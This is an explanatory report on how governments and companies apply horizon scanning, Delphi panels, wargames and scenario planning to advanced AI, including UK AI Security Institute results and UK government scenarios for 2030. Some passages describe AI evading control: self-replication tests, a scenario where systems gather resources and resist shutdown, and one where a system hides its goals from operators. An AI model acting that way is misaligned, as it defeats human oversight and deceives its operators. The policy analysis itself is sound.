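# How Governments, Militaries and Companies Use Foresight Methods on Advanced AI

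## What foresight methods are and how they differ from forecasting

Foresight is organised work on several possible futures that helps people prepare decisions. Governments, armed forces and companies use it when they must decide on spending, laws or equipment years before they can know how events will turn out. Many governments have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017, when national governments began to publish AI strategies. The four recurring methods are horizon scanning, scenario planning, Delphi panels, and wargames or tabletop exercises. None of them began with AI, and the last three got much of their modern form from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that the US Air Force funded in the early Cold War.

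### Two kinds of product

People most often confuse foresight with forecasting, a closely related practice. The easiest way to tell them apart is by what the client receives.

A forecaster defines an event precisely enough for someone to check later whether it happened, and gives it a probability or a date. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) records that a panel on the prevention of war put the chance of another major war within ten years at 10 per cent, and no such war occurred in that time. A single result proves little, but over many questions analysts can score a forecaster, for instance with the Brier score, and check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

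A foresight exercise produces descriptions of possible futures, a list of early signs to watch for, or a record of what officials did in a simulated crisis. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell produced an early example in the years after 1967. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of the company's planning, describes two contrasting worlds. In the "Belle Epoque", growth continued, there was no general shortage of raw materials, and multinational companies came to dominate world trade. In the "world of internal contradictions", politics constrained the supply of oil, governments regulated the industry, and the big oil companies declined and died. A manager could ask whether a proposed investment would make sense in both worlds.

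The argument for using scenarios came from Pierre Wack, the planner most closely associated with them at Shell. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) reports his observation that forecasts tend to fail just when a company needs them most, before a major shift that makes its whole strategy obsolete. Forecasters usually assume that the future will resemble the present, and for long periods they are right. The drawback of scenarios is that nobody can score them for accuracy. If none of a planner's scenarios happen, the planner can still say, perhaps correctly, that the exercise widened people's thinking. Planners also disagree about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios.

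Older documents use the words differently. Gordon and Helmer defined "forecasting" as mapping out possible futures and "predicting" as choosing a single one, so their forecasting is close to what planners now call foresight. Their results still included many dates and numbers that can be checked. They expected a world population of around 8 billion by 2100, but Bauman (2020) pointed out in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short RAND retrospective, that it had already reached 7.8 billion.

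### Where the four methods came from

A **Delphi panel** is a group of experts who answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. RAND researchers developed the method from studies of decision-making that began in 1948. They found that face-to-face discussion gave too much influence to whoever talked most or had the most authority. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gives the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

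Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study applied the method to the long-range future. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and divided them into six panels on subjects ranging from scientific breakthroughs to weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. The science panel first listed inventions that seemed needed and feasible within fifty years, then estimated how likely each was to arrive in each of a series of time intervals. From these estimates, Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each expert thought an invention had a 50% chance of arriving. They then told the panel the group's position and asked members who disagreed to explain why.

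Some estimates moved a long way. The median year for widespread use of drugs to change personality went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Gordon and Helmer could not say how much of this was due to persuasion, because they had reworded the question between rounds and the panel's membership had changed. More than half of the 82 respondents were RAND staff or consultants, so the group was a narrow sample of expert opinion.

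In a **wargame**, people play opposing or differing parties, and their choices change what happens next. A **tabletop exercise** is lighter: participants take assigned roles and talk through their responses to a scripted crisis. Military staffs had played wargames for generations, and in the 1930s the German armed forces brought politicians, businessmen and propaganda officials into theirs. In the mid-1950s, RAND developed two rival versions of a political game for the nuclear age.

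The mathematicians wanted a game that produced numbers they could use in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. The social scientists wanted players to exercise judgement in a realistic setting. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study based on RAND's archives, the mathematicians' game led to nuclear war several times. In one session, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing a fictional Middle East, then occupied both countries. The social scientists' game never led to nuclear war, and its players became cautious, including some who had called for bold policies in lectures and articles.

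The study attributes the difference to realism, which made players feel the weight of their decisions. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it or rule it out because different people played under different rules. The comparison does show that designers' choices can change the outcome a great deal, so when any later game about AI ends in a war or a truce, analysts can infer little about how likely either is.

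Goldhamer and Speier, who built the social scientists' version, made modest claims for it. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959), they valued such games for education, for trying out a strategy before real events test it, and for identifying problems that need research. Universities and the US State Department adopted the model. RAND also credits a 1961 game with the idea for the hotline between Washington and Moscow. That would make it a rare case of a game with a traceable result, though RAND ran the game itself.

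A **scenario** is a coherent description of one possible future, usually written as one of a set. The business magazine strategy+business traces scenario planning to short stories that Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at RAND, began telling in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Kahn later helped to found the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that offered the technique to large companies. In 1967 Wack and another Shell planner, Ted Newland, joined an exercise there that looked ahead to the year 2000. At the time, Shell relied on a computer model whose five-year forecasts predicted steady expansion. A 2013 Harvard Business Review article recounts that Newland and a colleague, Henk Alkema, then wrote the company's first oil-price scenarios, which reached senior executives by mid-1971.

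Wack later claimed that a set of scenarios from 1972 had allowed Shell to foresee the jump in oil prices around the 1973 embargo, and management writers repeated this until it became the method's founding legend. The University of Oxford's *Pierre Wack Memorial Library* says more cautiously that his work helped alert directors to possible causes of the shocks. *Ghost in a Shell* is more sceptical. It agrees that the planners had identified political control of oil production as a danger well before the embargo. But it also shows that the company circulated its first scenarios among British and American policymakers to warn them about the oil-exporting countries, and that planners wanted the stories to spread an image of future success for the company. Scenario writers with an interest in the outcome, including those at AI companies and ministries, can use a set of futures to persuade as well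 as to explore.

**Horizon scanning** is the systematic search for early signs of change that may matter to an organisation. Its origins are less clear than those of the other three methods. *Ghost in a Shell* applies the term to the Hudson exercise of 1967, even though that exercise ended in scenarios. The two methods still overlap in practice, because scanners collect the developments that scenario writers later use to build their scenarios.

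### Why advanced AI is hard to plan for

"Advanced AI" is a loose label for the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and the stronger ones that may follow. The planning literature often uses two narrower terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and transformative AI. AGI usually means a system that matches people at most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system that reasons well but handles long projects badly could meet the first definition but not the second. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. It need not resemble a human mind, and historians might not agree that a system had qualified until long afterwards.

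Because the definition of AGI is contested, two experts who give different dates for it may disagree about the technology or only about the word. RAND's 1964 panel on automation tried to solve this problem with a test. Its item was a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, where "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to printed questions. The study's summary of the world in 2000 included "high-IQ machines". Such a definition makes a forecast checkable but leaves open whether the machine could do anything else.

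The lack of past cases is a deeper difficulty. Someone who estimates loan defaults or flood damage starts from a record of earlier loans and floods. No society has yet lived through the arrival of machines that match people at most cognitive work, so planners reach for analogies such as electricity or nuclear weapons, and their conclusions depend heavily on which analogy they choose. The technology also changes faster than government does. The OECD's *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies* starts from the question of how AI policies can possibly keep pace.

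Planners distinguish between risk and deep uncertainty. Under risk, people know the probabilities. An insurer cannot predict whose house will burn down, but can estimate roughly how many will from decades of claims. Under deep uncertainty, people do not know the full range of outcomes, so they cannot assign a probability to each one. Many questions about AI fall somewhere between the two, because analysts can name some outcomes but cannot agree on the odds and suspect they have missed others.

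Forecasting is strongest near the first pole. How far it extends towards the second is disputed, since forecasters do give probabilities for events without precedent and can be scored on those that resolve. Foresight suits the middle ground better, because planners can prepare for several outcomes without first agreeing on the odds. But it is also limited near the second pole. Gordon and Helmer admitted that a study such as theirs could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs and had to concentrate on developments that could be extrapolated from the present. Scenario writers and game designers face a similar limit, since they can work only with futures that somebody in the room can imagine.

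### Who uses these methods on AI

National governments are the most visible users. Ministries commission scenarios and expert panels, officials rehearse AI emergencies, and armed forces run games about competition between states. AI companies and research institutes produce their own scenarios and exercises. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a network for government foresight staff and reports calls for governments to build foresight capacity because AI's longer-term effects remain uncertain. These are all examples of foresight about AI. *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), published by the OECD and the World Economic Forum, covers a separate subject, the use of AI tools by foresight practitioners, and surveys 167 of them in 55 countries.

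One study, *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025), checked national AI strategies for eight foresight methods. It found expert panels in 80 per cent of the strategies, horizon scanning in 65 per cent, scenario development in 55 per cent and Delphi studies in 25 per cent. Two coders read each document, and their initial agreement was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

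The sample supports these figures less well than their precision suggests. The text puts the number of strategies at "15-20", but the table lists 20 countries. Since every share is a multiple of five, 20 is probably the true number, in which case the Delphi figure represents five countries. The stated period is 2017 to 2025, yet the newest document in the table dates from September 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. The table lists Singapore's 2019 strategy, although the government published a successor in 2023. The paper's claims about recent strategies therefore rest on three documents from 2021.

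The way the strategies were selected and coded probably inflates the percentages. Azin and Zandhessami gave priority to strategies that already covered "anticipatory elements", which favours governments that do foresight. They also counted implicit use, where a document uses a technique without naming it. On that basis, almost any government that consults specialists could be counted as using an expert panel, even if the panel had nothing to do with exploring alternative futures. The ranking is more believable than the percentages, because consulting experts is quick and routine, while a Delphi study takes months. The eight categories also leave out wargames and tabletop exercises, so the count doesn't show how many governments have rehearsed an AI crisis.

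## Horizon scanning: looking for early signs of change in AI

Horizon scanners look for what planners call "weak signals", which are ambiguous early signs whose importance is not yet clear. Examples include an odd laboratory result or a new kind of fraud. Scanners decide which signals deserve attention and pass those on to people who can act.

People also use the name "horizon scanning" for work that is closer to reading the news. According to *Trouble on the horizon*, many studies of invasive species that are called horizon scanning look only for near-term threats and so do not qualify, and neither do surveys of hot topics. In medicine, horizon scanners set a time range. The UK NSC's *horizon scanning*, guidance from the committee that advises British ministers on health screening, cites a review that found scanning most useful for technologies two to fifteen years away. Work on technologies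 less than two years away does not count as horizon scanning.

### From source to watch list

Horizon scanners begin by choosing where to look. RedETS, a Spanish programme that watches for new medical technologies other than drugs, relies mainly on PubMed (a database of medical papers), the biomedical press and industry. These supplied 23.6, 22.2 and 20.3 per cent of its finds respectively, according to *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025). Other scanners add social media, surveys and workshops. The further ahead they look, the more sources they need, because young technologies leave few traces. More sources also bring more irrelevant signals, which *Horizon Scanning for Medical Technologies* calls "noise". The opposite danger is "silence", when a search misses something relevant.

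A scan of data policy by the Governance Lab (GovLab) at New York University illustrates the later steps. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zable and Verhulst, 2026) describes two workshops with nineteen senior practitioners from national governments, the World Bank, the OECD, Microsoft and elsewhere. The researchers consulted practitioners because much of what they wanted to know had not yet been written down.

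One case from the workshops was a navigation app in Taiwan that showed drivers an accurate countdown at red lights. The government kept the official timings on protected networks and had never released them. The company worked them out from GPS traces and the pattern of vehicles stopping.

The organisers first asked participants to name developments that seemed emerging, under-recognised or structurally important, without giving them a framework that might steer their answers. Participants then looked for the forces behind each candidate and asked whether it would last. The traffic-light development fairly clearly will, because phones will go on producing location traces and software keeps getting better at finding patterns in them. In the third step, participants tested each claim against their own experience and looked for counter-examples. They used the Taiwanese case in this step as an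 example of the claim that a company can obtain sensitive knowledge without ever getting the data.

After the workshops, Zable and Verhulst coded the notes. They kept themes that came up in both workshops and from several kinds of institution, merged those that overlapped, and set aside items that reflected a single institution's circumstances. Seven signals remained. The third, illustrated by the traffic lights, is that inference is changing the foundations of data governance. They advise regulators to ask whom the inferred knowledge affects and who can challenge it, as well as who owns the dataset.

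The observation became less specific on its way to becoming a signal. A transport ministry could have acted on the original case immediately, for example by checking what else outsiders could work out about its network. The finished signal applies to every government but is too general to suggest a specific action. It is also no longer a very weak signal, since many senior officials already recognise the theme.

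### Who scans for advanced AI

Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight centre, produced one of the broader lists in *Foresight on AI* (2025). Its ten insights came from a literature review, discussions with government analysts and long conversations with AI experts. For each insight, staff examined the situation today, then possible futures, then the implications for policy.

The second insight starts from the observation that AI can help people with limited programming skills write malicious software. As possible futures, the Canadian analysts described malware that changes its own code to evade defences, and small groups that overwhelm air defences with swarms of cheap drones. The implications included states losing traditional advantages, such as surveillance, and private AI firms playing a larger role in security and intelligence. By early 2026 the list had grown to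 twenty insights, and the centre had built four scenarios from them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 of the most capable AI models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave its first public account of the results. In early 2024 models could complete just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks, and by late 2025 they completed about half. In 2025 the institute also tested its first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which normally require more than ten years of experience. The length of the tasks that models could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months.

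The institute also watches for abilities that an AI system would need to escape human control. In its tests of self-replication, where a model tries to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The testers had not seen any model try this unprompted. The institute warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast. Strictly speaking, it is not a horizon scan either, because the testers measure what models can already do, but such measurements can show when a weak signal has become a strong one.

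By early 2026, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2026), national AI safety and security institutes put the cyber doubling time at 4.7 months, down from the earlier figure of eight. At the new rate, the length of task grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold at the old one. The British testers had described eight months as an upper bound, so part of the change may be a correction rather than a real acceleration.

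In an April 2026 report, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) asked what might come after the current approach of training ever larger models (summarised in Horton, 2026, *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*). They identified 15 emerging approaches, including new model architectures, training methods and hardware, and judged how far each could fix the weaknesses of current systems in performance, reliability, adaptability and originality. They expect progress to come more from combining these approaches than from any single breakthrough, and they expect access to large-scale computing to keep separating the leading countries from the rest. They also think that automating AI research could greatly increase the number of approaches developers pursue at once, which would make scanning harder. They recommend, among other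 things, a standing, cross-disciplinary body to assess AI for national security.

The United States has written a similar duty into law. Many of the nearly two dozen AI provisions in its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 are meant to speed up adoption (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026), but Section 1535 concerns the longer term. It required the secretary of defence to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025).

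The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services sit on it. The committee must meet at least once every three months. Its duties include analysing the technologies that could lead to AGI, assessing whether adversaries are pursuing it, and drafting a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist now. The law reserves no seats for AI companies or independent researchers, although the secretary may add representatives of defence innovation centres.

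Congress listed what the committee must watch: current and emerging models, software agents, brain-inspired computing, cognitive science, infrastructure and new chip designs. Members may add to the list. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, an earlier version of the bill defined AGI in roughly the usual way. The final text does not define AGI and gives members no way to decide whether a system "approaches" it.

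The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027, only 21 months after the deadline for creating it. The section calls for one report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part.

### Where scans break down

GovLab kept a theme only if several independent people raised it. This rule protects a scan from one participant's pet concern, but it also removes observations that only one person has made so far, including many early signs of change. The Taiwanese app presumably survived because it illustrated something that people elsewhere recognised. Zable and Verhulst acknowledge that experts tend to converge on current concerns and defer to high-status colleagues.

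Scanners can instead favour little-known issues. For *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, participants cut 70 candidate issues to 20 and favoured those that were still relatively unknown outside the field. This lets in more unusual ideas, but more of the chosen issues will come to nothing. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* instead widened the group from 27 people in Britain and the United States to 38 people in 13 countries, which makes it more likely that a participant has seen an unusual development.

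Horizon scanners are also drawn to familiar AI approaches for a technical reason. The CETaS researchers warn that developers have optimised existing systems so heavily that newer approaches may look unpromising in the short term. Scanners who rank approaches by current test results will therefore tend to drop ones that become important later.

Most lists also leave readers to set their own priorities. Eight of the ten Canadian headlines contain "could" or "may", and the order of the insights doesn't indicate their likelihood, so a minister with money to prepare for two of them gets little help in choosing. Zable and Verhulst map how their seven signals feed one another, but they attach no probabilities either, because they wanted to diagnose changes under way rather than predict outcomes. That is reasonable, but somebody still has to set priorities afterwards. Readers often can't reconstruct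 how scanners made their choices, because the field has no standard for reporting how they select and rank what they find, as *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* points out.

People who scan for changes in advanced AI also depend on the companies they watch. The AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). If a company stopped cooperating, the institute would see a new model only when customers did. Horizon scanners in medicine rely on companies too, and *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* attributes timely warnings in England to active engagement with them. But a drug company must go to a regulator before it can sell its product, so scanners hear of a new drug before most patients do.

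Governments also withhold information. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute explains that it had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It still does not publish the details of its high-risk tests, to prevent misuse. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outside scanners from checking some of the most worrying results.

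The last weakness is slow publication. The Canadian report of February 2025 calls GPT-4 Turbo the most powerful general-purpose model of the day. OpenAI had introduced that model in November 2023 and released stronger ones since, so part of the scan was out of date when it appeared. British government officials took a similar time to publish their AI scenarios, which they developed in 2023 and released in April 2025.

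The two-year minimum used in medical horizon scanning suits AI poorly. If the length of cyber tasks that AI systems can complete kept doubling every eight months, it would grow eightfold in two years. If it doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold. Changes too near for a medical scan to include could therefore transform what an AI system can do. Looking much further ahead is also difficult. *Alternative AI*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, calls predictions about AI at five years "inherently unreliable".

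More frequent reviews help. The CETaS team meets government and industry partners every quarter to discuss technological trends (Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva, 2026, *Emerging Technology Trends to Watch in 2026*), and the Pentagon committee must meet as often. Even so, at the faster rate, the length of cyber tasks would grow by more than half between meetings.

### How often scanners are right

The best measurements of horizon scanning's accuracy come from medicine, where horizon scanners warn health services about new treatments and researchers can later check which ones mattered. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) treated the predictions of Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre like the results of a diagnostic test. Three to five years after each prediction, experts judged whether the technology had made a significant impact.

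The centre had flagged 71 per cent of the technologies that turned out to matter and had correctly passed over 73 per cent of those that did not. However, only 14 per cent of the technologies it flagged went on to matter. Together, these figures imply that important technologies were rare. About six in every 100 would have mattered, and the scanners would have flagged four of those six along with about 25 others.

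Of the technologies the centre passed over, 98 per cent turned out to be unimportant, but anyone who dismissed all 100 without looking would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The 71 per cent figure is also uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 36 to 92 per cent, which is about what you would get if the scanners had caught five of seven important technologies.

To study what scanners missed, researchers need a list of important developments that doesn't come from the scanners' own files. Simpson and colleagues used expert opinion and admitted that it was an imperfect standard. Packer, Fung and Stevens (2012), in *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity*, used databases from the centre's users and from partners abroad.

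The Spanish evaluation lacks such an outside list, so it cannot measure how many technologies the programme missed. RedETS identified 338 technologies between 2016 and 2023. Of those from its main sources, 31 per cent later received a full assessment, in every case three years after the scanners had found them. That is a useful lead, but a full assessment shows that officials thought a technology worth studying, which is weaker evidence than a change in patient care.

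Timing is hard to predict even at short range. Doos (2016) checked predictions of when new drugs would be licensed and found that fewer than two-thirds of those made in the last two years before licensing were accurate. These scanners had well-informed sources and were predicting when a known product would arrive, which is much easier than predicting what will arrive.

Horizon scanning is harder for AI than for medicine. No public register lists the models in development in the way that trial registers list drugs, and a general-purpose model has no single use whose effects experts can judge a few years later. The British medical result is therefore better treated as an optimistic benchmark than as an estimate of how accurate AI scans are. If an AI scan did equally well, six out of seven warnings would come to little. Acting on the warnings would still be worthwhile if each response took only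 a week of an analyst's time, but not if each one set off a new spending programme. As a rough rule, acting on a warning makes sense if early action on a real change would save more than about seven times what the response costs.

Simpson and colleagues could calculate these rates because they knew which technologies the centre had considered and judged unimportant. Nobody can run the same check on a scan that publishes ten insights and discards the other candidates, so government scanners would benefit from keeping a dated list of what they rejected and why. They would also need to record what happened after each warning. Simpson and colleagues noted that early warnings can reduce a technology's impact, because health services use them to control its spread. This problem is more acute for the AI Security Institute, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit with finding dozens of vulnerabilities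 in models before release. If a company repairs a flaw in time, a simple count of later harms would make the warning look like a false alarm.

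## Scenario planning: how the UK government built its AI scenarios for 2030

A horizon scan gives officials a list of separate developments, but to plan they also need to know how those developments could combine. For example, powerful AI that anyone can download poses different problems from equally powerful AI that two companies control. Scenario writers work out these combinations and describe a few in enough detail for officials to test their plans against them.

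The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, has built two sets of AI scenarios for 2030. It built the first quickly in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) presents that set. The second followed in June 2026.

### From 27 uncertainties to 32 futures

More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government departments contributed through workshops and reviews. The work first produced a list of 27 uncertainties about AI, such as whether open-source models would keep pace with those of the largest companies. GO-Science grouped these into five "critical uncertainties", meaning factors that are both unpredictable and very important to the outcome: how capable AI becomes, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries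 cooperate.

The office treated some other trends as fairly certain and included them in all five scenarios. Models would become more capable for at least a few years, a small group of companies would stay at or near the frontier, and AI would worsen existing harms such as disinformation.

For each critical uncertainty, GO-Science described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030:

- **Capability:** AI improves gradually and answers only when called on, or an early form of AGI acts without human input and improves itself.
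- **Access:** large technology companies own the models and control who uses them, or start-ups and open-source developers spread them widely.
- **Safety:** safeguards keep pace with AI, or companies put systems to new uses before anyone has fully tested them.
- **Use:** AI becomes part of many daily routines, or people and businesses make little of it and distrust it.
- **Cooperation:** countries share resources and align their rules, or they withhold resources and go their own ways.

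Two outcomes for each of five factors give 32 combinations. GO-Science acknowledged that using only two extremes was "an unrealistically binary simplification", but it did so to keep the number of combinations manageable. Five levels per factor would have given 3,125. GO-Science put the detail back when it wrote the stories.

### Which combinations can hold together

GO-Science narrowed down the 32 combinations using morphological analysis, in which analysts list the possible outcomes of several factors and remove inconsistent combinations. They compare each outcome with every outcome of the other factors, which here meant checking 40 pairs. If experts reject one pair, such as high capability with open access, they eliminate eight combinations, because the other three factors have 2 × 2 × 2 possible outcomes.

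This left 13 combinations. The experts voted on them, and GO-Science chose five that it considered diverse and interesting enough.

The office's account of its method does not list the 19 combinations it removed, but the office did publish the pairs of outcomes that the experts thought went together most naturally. These pairs are enough for a reconstruction. The table compares two example futures with the experts' views, counting the mirror image of a favoured pair as a fit. Both futures have very capable AI, open access and weak safety. In future A, people use AI heavily and countries cooperate closely. In future B, people use it little and countries do not cooperate.

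| Pair of factors | What the experts thought went together | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and access | High with controlled, low with open | Clash | Clash |
| Capability and safety | Either extreme with weak safety | Fit | Fit |
| Capability and use | No view published | – | – |
| Capability and cooperation | High with low cooperation | Clash | Fit |
| Access and safety | Open with weak safety | Fit | Fit |
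| Access and use | Controlled with high use, open with low | Clash | Fit |
| Access and cooperation | Controlled with high cooperation | Clash | Fit |
| Safety and use | Strong with high use, weak with low | Clash | Fit |
| Safety and cooperation | Strong with high cooperation, weak with low | Clash | Fit |
| Use and cooperation | High with high | Fit | Fit |

Future A conflicts with the experts' views on six of the ten pairs. The experts thought that big companies were better at getting the public to adopt a technology, and that people would not trust systems with safety problems. They also expected very capable AI to set off an arms race, and countries to struggle to cooperate over models whose spread nobody controlled. Future A was therefore a natural candidate for removal.

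Future B has only one clash and was kept as the scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI". In the late 2020s, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into autonomous agents that can plan and carry out long tasks. Criminals and careless users do serious damage within weeks, before the big companies catch up.

The remaining clash is that the experts expected the most capable AI to stay with companies rich in data and computing power. The writers dealt with this by imagining a breakthrough that needs little computing power and comes partly from developers who left the big laboratories because they worried about concentrated power. A clash therefore doesn't rule out a future if somebody can tell a believable story around it. GO-Science did not publish the threshold at which a combination became too implausible, so an outsider repeating the exercise cannot be sure of arriving at the same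 13.

The other four scenarios were:

- **AI Disrupts the Workforce:** companies use capable but narrow systems to automate jobs, and the public turns against them.
- **AI "Wild West":** many suppliers, including authoritarian states, sell moderately capable systems, and fraud and cybercrime overwhelm the authorities.
- **Advanced AI on a Knife Edge:** a company launches what appears to be AGI, which passes the agreed safety checks, but experts doubt that the checks are good enough.
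- **AI Disappoints:** progress is slower than people hoped, and investors move their money elsewhere.

### The five scenarios of 2026

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the whole set of scenarios. The office worked with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and rewrote the evidence behind every factor. It kept the five uncertainties, renaming some, and added a sixth by separating job losses from how widely people use AI, so that officials would not confuse the two.

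Each factor now has a score from 1 to 5, relative to 2026 and to what seems plausible by 2030. A score of 1 for capability still means AI far stronger than in 2026, and a score of 5 for security still allows some malicious use. Neither end of a scale is more certain than the other, but Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a news article for civil servants, wrongly presents each scale as running from the least to the most unpredictable outcome.

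The five scenarios fall into three groups, according to whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030.

In **Slow Burn**, AI progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and good data and reach the limits of current designs. AI writes nearly all code and works as well as a competent assistant on well-defined tasks, but people remain better at open-ended work. A fall in AI share prices in 2028 ruins many start-ups and holds back British growth without causing a recession. Populist parties campaign against AI, and organisations restrict what AI may do. Job losses are mostly in junior roles.

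In **Open Frontier** (slowed), AI is about as capable as in Slow Burn, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have nearly caught up with the best private ones. Businesses switch to them because they are cheap. Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe. Attackers generally stay ahead of defenders, and operators sometimes lose control of AI systems that gather resources and evade attempts to shut them down.

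In the **Augmented Growth** scenario, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can carry out projects that would take an experienced worker a month or longer. Law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most decisions. After some dangerous incidents, allied countries agree on safety standards. Unemployment stays stable, wages rise, and the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s.

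**Transformation Economy** (continued). AI has the same abilities, but two American companies hold nearly the whole market and most employers use AI to replace staff. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Consumers spend less, profits flow abroad, and Britain loses almost all the growth it had expected from AI.

In **Take-Off** (taken off), AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The United States controls them through a partnership between government and companies. China is close behind, and both countries neglect safety as they race. The leading system developed its own goals during training and hides them from its operators. It also controls critical infrastructure.

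| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Scenarios with the same capability score are useful to compare. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI, but unemployment is stable in one and at recession level in the other. An employment minister can see from this that ownership and the decision to keep people involved might matter as much as the technology, though the comparison doesn't prove it, since the writers chose both outcomes.

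The middle group may be a cautious reading of "continued". GO-Science cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that in February 2026 the best models could complete software tasks that take people about 12 hours, with a success rate of about half. It also cites a doubling time of roughly seven months for the length of tasks AI can complete. On that trend, AI would complete tasks that take people a month by about the middle of 2028 and nearly two years by the end of 2030. GO-Science notes that METR's figures come from structured tasks with easily checked results and do not measure messier work, which is a good reason not to extend the trend to every profession. For software alone, however, "a month or longer" is near the low end of what the trend implies.

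GO-Science states that it used the same method as in 2023, but its account of the update describes reviews and workshops and mentions no new shortlist or vote. Listing every combination would have been a large task, since six factors with five levels each give 15,625 combinations, although analysts would need to judge only 375 pairs of levels. Four of the five new scenarios are instead based on old ones, so they reflect what experts found believable in 2023.

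### What GO-Science changed, and a score that does not match

The web edition of the 2023 report includes scores for the old scenarios, which allows a direct comparison with the new ones. The table shows the old score before the arrow and the new score after it. It omits Augmented Growth because that scenario has no predecessor.

| Old scenario → new scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
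|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints → Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| AI "Wild West" → Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce → Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge → Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI → merged into Take-Off | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

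GO-Science gives two different scores for access in Slow Burn. In the annex that explains the changes, access goes "from 1 to 2". The scenario itself has a 3, both on the web and in the GO-Science PDF, and the written description of its chart also puts distribution at around 3. A 3 fits the story better, since open-weight models have narrowed the gap and competition has made AI affordable. The 2 is probably left over from an earlier draft. The discrepancy doesn't affect officials who work from the story, but 3 is the better score for anyone copying the numbers into a model.

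The annex explains the main changes. GO-Science renamed AI Disappoints because it no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint outright, even if the strongest abilities took longer to arrive. It lowered capability in the successor to the "Wild West" so that the scenario would represent a slowdown. It raised adoption in Transformation Economy from 3 to 5 because employers could hardly replace as many workers as the old scenario described without using AI widely. The annex does not explain some smaller changes, such as the fall in capability from 4 to 3 in the same scenario.

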